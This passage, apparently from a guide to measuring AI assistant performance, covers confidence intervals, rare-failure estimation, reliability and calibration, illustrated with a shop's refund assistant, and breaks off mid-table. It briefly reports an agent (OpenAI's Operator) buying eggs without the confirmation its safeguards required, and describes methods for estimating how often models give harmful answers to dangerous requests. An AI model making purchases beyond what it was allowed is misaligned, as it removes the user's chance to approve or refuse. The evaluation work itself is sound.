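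Estimating a single rate p to within a margin w, with 95% confidence, takes a sample of n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/w². Measuring a wrong refund rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point therefore takes about 3,000 conversations, or $15,000 of staff time if people have to mark them all at $5 each. Half a point of wrong refunds costs the shop $20,000 a month, so the test is probably worth the money.

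### Small samples

All of this relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is unreliable when there are few results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object to using the theorem on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Such tests are common because expert questions are expensive to write.

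The usual replacement for a pass rate is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Result | Standard formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 passed | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 20 of 20 passed | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 450 of 500 passed | 87.4% to 92.6% | 87.1% to 92.3% |

When a system passes 20 tests in a row, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval includes failure rates of up to 16%. With 500 test conversations, the two methods give nearly the same interval.

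Bowyer and colleagues checked the methods on 80,000 simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, where they knew the true pass rate. At 100 questions, the standard formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test results, also fell short. Wilson intervals did well, as did Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about which pass rates are plausible (a prior) and update it with the results. When the simulated questions came in groups, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every test size.

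Bowyer and colleagues start by treating every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so the result depends almost entirely on the data. This is their answer to the standard complaint about Bayesian methods, that the prior is a matter of opinion. They don't dispute that Miller's formulas work for large tests, but they see no reason to use them on small ones when the alternatives take one more line of code.

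How far a confidence interval can be trusted depends on the metric as well as the sample size. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested interval methods on 24 medical imaging tasks, with 19 trained models for each type of task. A trustworthy interval needed anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand cases, and scores that give every category equal weight needed more than scores that pool all the cases. The shop would face the same problem if it gave the pass rates of fluent and second-language customers equal weight in an average, because the smaller group would contribute most of the uncertainty.

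### The danger of many comparisons

A 5% false alarm rate applies to one comparison. If a shop compares 30 customer groups with the average and none of them really differs, the chance that at least one appears to differ is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, assuming the comparisons are independent.

The simplest way to correct for multiple comparisons is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's procedure is slightly less strict: it applies that threshold only to the smallest p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance), then loosens it step by step for the larger ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it reports, which suits a team that wants a list of groups to investigate and can tolerate a few false alarms.

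*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applies Holm's correction to a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant, including the one between first and second place, though each of the three would have passed a 5% test by itself. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so could not pair the questions, and some of these gaps might have been significant in a paired analysis. MMLU is about as large as benchmarks get, and most rankings are based on far fewer questions.

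Corrections only work if evaluators count every comparison they made. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) handles this well by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its main tests and labelling the rest exploratory. The shop could name wrong refunds as its main comparison and treat a surprising result for one customer group as a reason to run a new test.

Checking the results early is a less obvious form of multiple comparison. Suppose the shop checks after every 100 conversations, up to 500, and stops as soon as the new version appears significantly different. Its chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. The shop should fix the number of conversations in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

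### These questions or questions like them

A score of 90% can describe how well the assistant handles these 500 conversations, or estimate how well it would handle all conversations like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. Their uncertainty differs even when the score is the same.

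Suppose the assistant always passes 80% of the conversations and passes the other 20% half the time, depending on chance. The shop's average pass rate is 90%. Its uncertainty has one part that comes from the choice of conversations, with a variance of 0.04, and another that comes from the assistant's own inconsistency, with a variance of 0.05. Running each conversation K times divides only the inconsistency part by K:

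SE² (generalised) = (0.04 + 0.05/K)/500

SE² (benchmark) = (0.05/K)/500

| 95% margin | Each conversation run once | Each conversation run five times |
|---|---|---|
| On these 500 conversations | ±2.0 points | ±0.9 points |
| On conversations like them | ±2.6 points | ±2.0 points |

Repeats efficiently narrow the margin for benchmark accuracy but soon stop helping with generalised accuracy. If the shop used the same 2,500 runs on 2,500 different conversations, its margin for generalised accuracy would be ±1.2 points. The shop should not turn down the assistant's randomness setting for the test to remove the inconsistency. Miller warns that this changes the behaviour under test and can make scores vary more from question to question.

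A shop nearly always wants generalised accuracy, because no customer will repeat a test conversation word for word. Benchmark accuracy makes sense when the test items include every case that matters, such as 40 legally required statements that the assistant must get right.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that other fields have long used. A simple version is the formula for the chance of success from the first section, rearranged and with its steepness fixed at 1:

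ln[p/(1 − p)] = θ − b

As before, θ is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The model estimates each system's ability directly but treats the difficulties as random draws from a population, which is why statisticians call it "mixed". Averaging over that population gives the generalised accuracy.

Researchers tested the mixed model on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the mixed model gave similar scores to simpler methods but in many cases narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A buyer who assumes that a difference in benchmark accuracy is also a difference in generalised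 accuracy would pay for an advantage that might not hold on new questions.

The model also estimates how hard each question is. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the tested systems than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the systems. The systems averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their errors followed different patterns. When reading simple tables, they tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. They were more erratic on each question in the task about logical fallacies. A developer could fix the table-reading failures by finding the questions that cause them, but would struggle to fix the logical-fallacy failures that way.

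The narrower intervals depend on assumptions. The test questions have to resemble a random sample of the questions that matter, as they do for the simple average. Repeated answers to a question should be independent once the statistical model has accounted for the question's difficulty. In the usual version, the difficulties also have to follow a bell curve. A test with 400 very easy conversations and 100 very hard ones would break this last assumption. Fitting the statistical model provides some ways to check the assumptions, and a bad fit can reveal a badly designed test.

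The shop does not need a mixed model to test one assistant on several hundred unrelated conversations. NIST confirms that the simple average with its ordinary standard error gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy, though these intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy. A mixed model becomes useful when the shop compares several systems over repeated runs or wants to know where the uncertainty comes from.

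*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the software around a model. It analyses 30,859 test runs from 22 benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the benchmarks' reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models regardless of the surrounding software. Even an unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10, because most of the uncertainty came from having tried so few kinds of surrounding software. The estimates are rough, since nine of the benchmarks covered only two or three kinds each. The shop can trust a good test to compare two complete assistants, but a supplier's claim that its model is "better at customer service" needs evidence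 from more than one set-up.

### Failures that never appeared in the test

The shop's target is to disclose customer data in at most 1 in 100,000 conversations. Suppose it runs 3,000 trials and sees no disclosures. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. But at 100,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 disclosures a month, while the target allows at most one.

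In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To show that disclosures are rarer than 1 in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 trials without a disclosure, equal to three months of real conversations. Even an assistant whose true rate was half the target would fail this test 78% of the time, because it would make at least one disclosure.

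The shop can do much better by concentrating its tests on conversations where a disclosure is possible. Suppose only 1% of conversations involve anything risky, such as a failed login or a question about somebody else's order. Then 3,000 trials of that kind with no disclosures would put the upper bound on the overall rate at 0.1% of 1%, or 1 in 100,000. This bound holds only if the other 99% are safe. A fault in the order look-up tool could expose data to a customer who only asked when a parcel would arrive, and the 3,000 trials would miss it.

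Companies with access to the inside of a model have another option. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They adjust a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect harmful outputs from it, and give each output a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

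A harmful output that the unsafe version produces 100 times as often as the original counts as a hundredth of a failure, and a harmless output counts as zero. The average of these values over all the samples estimates how often the original would cause harm. These estimates matched the results of brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

The same researchers showed why asking each question once is a poor safety test. They put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely wording, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one wording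 may be badly wrong for another.

Pernice and Aranguri report larger savings in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They blend a model with a less safe variant, measure failures at blends where they are common, and extend the trend to the original model. This took up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling. However, they tested only one small model, and the task was to separate requests that succeed at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never do, which is easier than estimating a rate.

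*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures without access to the model's internals. The method estimates how often a mild failure occurs, then what fraction of those failures are more severe, and so on up to the rare failure, and multiplies the probabilities. If one response in ten is unusually long, one in ten of those is extremely long, and one in ten of those never seems to end, the probability of a seemingly endless response is 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers could estimate the probability of runaway answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4. But their prompts came from an artificial random process, and the probabilities changed a great deal when that process changed. They acknowledge that the figures are useful for comparing models under fixed conditions but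 do not estimate how often customers will see the failure.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone inputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that some inputs are much more dangerous than others. It measures, for each test input, the probability, however small, that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. It then examines how the highest probabilities grow as the number of inputs increases.

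They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores tend to follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that one input in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose the shop's supplier tests 1,000 customer messages. One message in 100 has at least a 1-in-a-million chance of triggering a disclosure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance. The line through those two points gives:

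| Share of messages | Chance of a disclosure from such a message | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |

No disclosure occurred in the test, but the supplier still has an estimate of how dangerous the worst message in a month's traffic will be. Measuring a 1-in-a-million chance through repeated trials would be impractically slow. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated trials by using the probability that the model assigned to one particular harmful text.

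In one study, researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small sets of requests to forecast how dangerous the worst request in a larger set would be. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. Underestimating the danger is the worse error for safety, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

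A factor of ten is a wide margin for the shop because it is the difference between one disclosure a month and ten. The forecasts also depend on only ten inputs, so a different test set could give a different line. A model is less likely to produce one particular text than to produce any harmful answer at all. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test. Most importantly, they drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails.

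OpenAI has tried to make test inputs more realistic by replaying past conversations with a new model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers recorded their predictions before seeing the outcomes. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. In 8 of 11 categories with large changes, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the previous model's rate was, though a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in nine. Eshra and colleagues point out that the method can't measure failure rates well when failures are rare enough, which is true of any direct count. The shop could still use the method to test for wrong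 refunds, by replaying last month's conversations with the new version and a copy of the refund tool.

### Software

The basic formulas fit in a spreadsheet, and free tools exist for anything more. SciPy, a widely used Python library, calculates Wilson intervals. Bowyer and colleagues provide a small library, bayes_evals, for Bayesian intervals. Chandrahas's evalci takes a table with one row per test item and returns intervals, paired comparisons, clustered errors, sample sizes and corrections for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas checked its results against independent implementations of the same methods.

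The user still has to describe the test correctly. If the shop's table has no column for the template, no program can account for the 500 conversations coming from 100 templates, so the interval will be too narrow.

### Errors that no interval covers

A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error, and a larger sample reduces only that error. Suppose the shop's grader misses one failure in five but never fails a good conversation. When it reports a pass rate of 90%, the real rate is 87.5%. With 500 conversations, the interval runs from 87.4% to 92.6% and barely includes the real rate. With 5,000, it runs from 89.2% to 90.8% and excludes it. More testing therefore makes the shop more certain of a wrong pass rate unless it first corrects for the grader's errors, as described in the previous section.

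No statistical correction can fix a metric that measures the wrong thing. If a shop counts customers who gave up as successes, a larger sample will reduce the uncertainty in its success rate, but the rate will still include those customers.

The hardest problem to guard against is customers using the assistant in ways the test didn't cover, because those uses may not exist yet when the shop runs the test. An interval calculated from October's conversations applies only to customers like October's. In January, when people return unwanted presents that somebody else bought, the assistant will get questions about receipts it has never seen and orders in other people's names. The true pass rate could then fall to 80%, even though the October interval was calculated correctly.

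## Testing whether a system behaves the same way every time

A pass rate of 90% does not show whether the assistant fails the same conversations every time or different ones. Reliability means performing as required every time under given conditions, and two assistants with the same pass rate can differ greatly in how reliable they are.

Suppose the shop runs each of its 500 test conversations five times with two assistants. The predictable assistant always fails the same 50 conversations and always passes the others. The erratic assistant has a one-in-ten chance of failing any conversation on any run. Both pass 90% of the 2,500 runs, but the results look very different once the shop sorts them by conversation:

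| Passes in five runs | Predictable assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 450 conversations | about 295 |
| 4 | 0 | about 164 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | about 41 |
| 0 | 50 | almost none |

The predictable assistant passes 90% of the conversations five times out of five. The erratic one manages 0.9⁵, or 59%.

The predictable assistant is easier to repair. Its developers can read the 50 failures, notice that most involve presents returned without a receipt, change the instructions and run the same conversations again to see whether the change worked. The erratic assistant will usually pass a conversation it previously failed, whether or not its developers have fixed anything, so a pass is weak evidence that a change worked.

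The predictable assistant is also easier to supervise, provided its failures have something recognisable in common. The shop can send every return without a receipt to staff and let the assistant handle the rest. The erratic assistant could go wrong in any conversation. The shop could have it make each refund decision three times before paying, and pass the case to staff whenever the answers differ. If the errors are independent, staff would see about 27% of the decisions, and only 0.1% would be wrong without anyone noticing. Repeating the decision wouldn't help with the predictable assistant, because it would make the same mistake each time.

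Most real systems fall between the two. The assistant in the previous section that was inconsistent on a fifth of its conversations also averages 90%, and it would pass all five runs on about 81% of its conversations.

### Scoring repeated runs

Two similar-looking measures answer opposite questions. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a conversation has passed c of n runs, the estimates are

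pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. A conversation that passed five of six runs has a pass rate of 83%, a pass@4 of 100% and a pass^4 of only 5/15, or 33%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate four versions of a program and keep the one that works. A customer who has received a wrong refund decision doesn't get to pick a better one, so the shop needs pass^k.

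If the assistant passes all five runs of one conversation, the formula for failures that never appeared in a test shows only that its failure rate on that conversation is probably below 45%. The shop can learn much more about the assistant as a whole by averaging repeated runs over many conversations.

Pass^k also mixes accuracy with consistency, because an assistant that fails everything scores zero however consistently it fails. Outcome consistency separates the two. For a task on which a share p of the runs succeeded, it is

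(2p − 1)²

This measure equals 1 if every run succeeded or every run failed, and 0 if the runs split evenly. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. The predictable assistant scores 1 on average and the erratic one about 0.71. An assistant that refused every refund would also score 1, so the measure is meaningless unless accuracy is reported with it.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt so far to measure reliability. They took four concerns from how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear plants and cars: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They divided these into twelve metrics and applied them to 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, in more than 500 benchmark runs.

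The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA requires an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. The study used the 165 tasks in its validation set. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and an agent passes if the bookings database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. They ran each task five times under the same conditions, then with reworded instructions, altered data formats and failing tools. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and they used a language model to search the transcripts for broken rules.

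Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores for the 15 agents in the final version of the study. On every metric, 1 is best:

| Group | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Types of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
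| | Resources | Whether runs take similar time and money | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Share of accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompts | Share of accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
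| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

The least accurate agent succeeded on 16.7% of tasks, but it had a higher outcome consistency (0.80) than ten of the other 14 agents because it kept failing the same tasks.

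Agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the sequence. For a shop, the sequence can matter even when the result is correct. If an assistant sometimes pays a refund before looking up the purchase, its connection will eventually drop between the two steps, and the refund will have been paid before anyone has checked the purchase.

Multiplying the two safety metrics, the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of the violations, gives the risk as the first section uses the term. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust than smaller ones, but often no more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

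### Whether reliability has lagged behind accuracy

The study's main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over the period, while reliability, averaged over the first three groups, improved only a little. The final version adds models released up to May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton University, the new models were noticeably more accurate and slightly more reliable on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

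The researchers fixed three problems in the study, and the overall trend remained. First, the preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five attempts scored the same as an even split. In *New Paper*, a plain account of the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported scores of 30% to 75%, which were too low because they were based on this formula. Second, agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in a nearby folder and through copies online. Third, a missing piece of software made agents fail every task with a certain type of spreadsheet, which would have looked like perfectly consistent failure by the model.

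The scale is a better reason to doubt that the improvements are "small". Accuracy among the 15 agents runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability runs only from 0.69 to 0.87. A weak agent starts with a high reliability score because it fails consistently, and because faults can't reduce an already low accuracy by much. Going from 0.69 to 0.87 closes more than half of the gap to a perfect score, so the improvements look small partly because of how the researchers built the measure. The researchers acknowledge that if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

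The evidence is also narrow. The τ-bench set is so small that one task makes up nearly 4% of it, and the researchers ran each benchmark with only one set of surrounding software. They also turned off random word choice where they could, so a system with normal settings may be less consistent than these scores imply.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure this, since a general-purpose agent has no fixed range of tasks and often no clear definition of failure. The shop can estimate something much closer to that probability, because it knows roughly what its customers ask and can define what counts as a wrong refund.

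### Easy questions asked repeatedly

For newer models, the best evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times and used those runs to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of a family's four questions four times.

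The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the 16-answer test. Four of the 18 models show how the scores can differ:

| Model | Single try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
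| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the predictable assistant. It succeeds at least once in four attempts almost exactly as often as it succeeds in all four, so it gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong. If its errors had occurred at random, it would have passed about 70% of the families instead of 92.4%. GPT-6 Luna is much more erratic. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

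Some of the drop in the last column is arithmetic, because the chance of at least one error rises when 16 answers in a row have to be right. A customer who asks one question still has a 97.8% chance of a correct answer from GPT-6.2 Astra. The stricter score matters more for a long task in which one mistake spoils the result.

Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the single-try score rose by 8 points and the 16-answer score by 24. Reliability therefore seems to have improved faster than accuracy, but this doesn't contradict the earlier study. By the same arithmetic, the 16-answer score rises with accuracy, which Rabanser and colleagues deliberately tried to remove from their metrics.

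These figures probably overstate how often models fail everyday requests, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On families without pictures, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the 16-answer test. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they would do so 16 times in a row.

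Some models became far more consistent when they reasoned longer before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the 16-answer test rose from 35% to 68% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting they tried, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. The shop should therefore test the setting it plans to use.

### How often to repeat a test

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers from the reliability study, recommends that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The comment also recommends that evaluators publish how much results vary on each task and not present a single run as proof that a system can do something reliably.

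NIST's view of the cost is reasonable if the evaluator wants only an average. As the previous section showed, 2,500 different conversations give a more precise pass rate than 500 conversations run five times each. But running each conversation only once can't distinguish the predictable assistant from the erratic one, however many conversations the evaluator uses. The shop could run most conversations once and repeat 100 of them, chosen at random, five times each. It should repeat more of the refund conversations, where inconsistency costs money. When it calculates a confidence interval, it has to treat the five runs of a conversation as a group.

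### Rewording the request

Real customers rarely use the exact wording of a test. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures how rewording questions affects results. On the school maths benchmark GSM8K, the median model failed at least one rewording for 18% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and succeeded on at least one rewording for 64% of those it had originally failed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the original wording gave a different result from most of the rewordings for 15% of questions.

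Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five versions of each instruction, with typing errors, abbreviations and half-sentences like those of real users. "I would like to return the blue coat I bought on 3 May" might become "hi want to send back blue coat, got it 3 may". Somebody at the shop should check that the new versions keep the original meaning before using them. If a rewording drops the word "unopened", the correct refund decision may change, and the assistant would then be right to answer differently.

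The researchers' score for this test is

prompt robustness = accuracy on rewordings / accuracy on originals

with a maximum of 1. An assistant that passes 90% of the originals and 81% of the rewordings scores 0.9. The ratio can hide a good deal, though. If rewording breaks 5% of the conversations and fixes another 5%, the score is a perfect 1. The shop should also count how many conversations changed their result, and compare that with how many change when it simply repeats the original wording. Otherwise it may blame the wording for ordinary variation between runs.

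Testing one rewording of a question is not enough to show that a system answers consistently. When one of the 12 best models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed any of the four variants of a question, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly on every run. For one question, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant.

### Changing formats and breaking tools

The assistant also depends on data from other programs, whose owners may change them without warning. To test whether it copes with such changes, evaluators change the data's format but not its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields, switched times from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock and wrapped results in an extra layer of formatting. The shop could change a delivery date from 2026-04-03 to 3 April 2026. It should not use 03/04/2026, which can also mean 4 March, because the tester would then be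 partly to blame for a wrong answer about the returns period.

To test how agents handle tool failures, the researchers put a program between the agent and its tools that made one in five calls go wrong. Most of the faults were timeouts, server errors, refusals due to too many requests, or lost connections. A few were incomplete, garbled or empty replies. Nearly all the agents coped well, but the test was milder than the one-in-five rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten would outlast the retries, so the agent would see a failure in roughly 2% of its calls.

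The shop should also test a more serious fault, in which the refund tool pays the money but times out before confirming it. An assistant that tries again may pay twice. The tester can make the copy of the refund tool fail this way and count the payments. If the assistant pays twice, the best fix is probably outside the model. The shop can attach a unique reference to each refund and have the payment system reject any reference it has already processed.

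Accuracy is a poor score for some of these tests because a safe handover to staff counts as a failure. The shop should count safe handovers separately from wrong refunds.

### Automation and assistance

How reliable a system has to be depends on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. If the assistant only drafts replies for the shop's staff, a success rate of 90% may save them a lot of time, and an inconsistent draft is just an annoyance. If it pays refunds by itself, every error affects a customer or the shop's finances. Rabanser and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought some for $31.43 without asking for the confirmation that OpenAI's own safeguards required, so the journalist had no chance to reject the purchase.

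Rabanser and colleagues agree in principle that reliability stops mattering once accuracy is high enough, but for high-stakes work without supervision they put the necessary accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999%. For the shop, that would mean from 100 failures a month down to one. An accuracy of 99.999% is reasonable for data disclosures but much too strict for misstatements of policy, most of which do little damage.

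The shop can set different standards for different tasks. It could automate refunds for returns with a receipt, if the assistant handles them correctly on every repeated run, and have staff approve the rest.

### Harmless variation

Some variation does no harm, and some is useful. A customer who asks for gift ideas twice will probably be glad to get different ones. The assistant can word the returns policy in different ways, provided all are correct, and it can look up an order and a delivery in either sequence.

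Variation matters when two customers with the same case get different treatment. If one receives a refund and the other doesn't, at least one of the decisions is wrong, and the shop will struggle to explain the difference to the customer who was refused. The tests should compare the decision, the amount paid and the facts stated, and ignore the wording.

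## Measuring whether a system knows when it is likely to be wrong

The shop can tolerate an assistant's mistakes if it can pick out the answers most likely to be wrong and send those questions to staff. To do this, it needs the assistant's stated confidence, which is the assistant's estimate of the probability that each answer is right.

### Where stated confidence comes from

There are four common ways to get a figure:

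- Token probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities that the model computed for each piece of text (token) in an answer gives the probability of that exact answer.
- Asking the model. The instructions tell the assistant to end each answer with a figure from 0% to 100%.
- Agreement among repeated answers. The shop puts the same question to the assistant ten times. If eight of the answers give a returns period of 30 days, the confidence in "30 days" is 80%.
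- A separately trained predictor. Another program learns from answers that staff have already marked, then estimates whether a new answer is right. Some predictors read the model's internal activity, and others read only the conversation.

Token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. "You have 30 days" and "We accept returns for 30 days" mean the same thing, but the model splits its probability between them, so each looks less certain than it should. Many suppliers also withhold these probabilities. A developer can run the answer through a second, open model instead, but as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this measures the second model's uncertainty about the first model's answer.

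Asking a model how confident it is costs the least and works with any model. Checking whether its repeated answers to a question agree also works with any model, but generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one. A predictor trained to detect wrong answers needs examples marked right or wrong, and it may fail on questions that don't resemble them.

### Calibration error, the Brier score and discrimination

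Suppose the shop tests the assistant on 500 difficult policy questions and asks it for a confidence figure each time. The assistant uses only three figures:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 170 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |
| All | 500 | 375 | 75% | |

Calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions at each level:

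calibration error = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.07

If a system states many different confidence levels, the evaluator must also sort its answers into bands such as 80–90%, and the result then depends partly on the choice of bands. Chance also affects the result, so even a perfectly calibrated assistant would have a calibration error of about 0.02 with 500 questions. Chance could explain the two five-point gaps here, but not the ten-point gap at 95%.

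The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer at 95% adds only 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 95% adds 0.9025. The sum over all 500 questions is 90.5, so the Brier score is 0.181. Lower is better, and an assistant that attached 50% to every answer would score 0.25. (The reliability tracker in the previous section reverses the scale, so that 1 is best.)

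Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. To measure it, evaluators imagine picking one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and work out how often the right one has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half. The 375 right and 125 wrong answers make 46,875 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 22,900 of them and ties in 15,075, so

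discrimination = (22,900 + 15,075/2)/46,875 = 0.65

Most papers call this measure AUROC. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. An assistant that gave 75% confidence to each of these answers would have a calibration error of zero, because 75% of them are right. But the shop could not use those figures to decide which questions to send to staff.

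| Assistant | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
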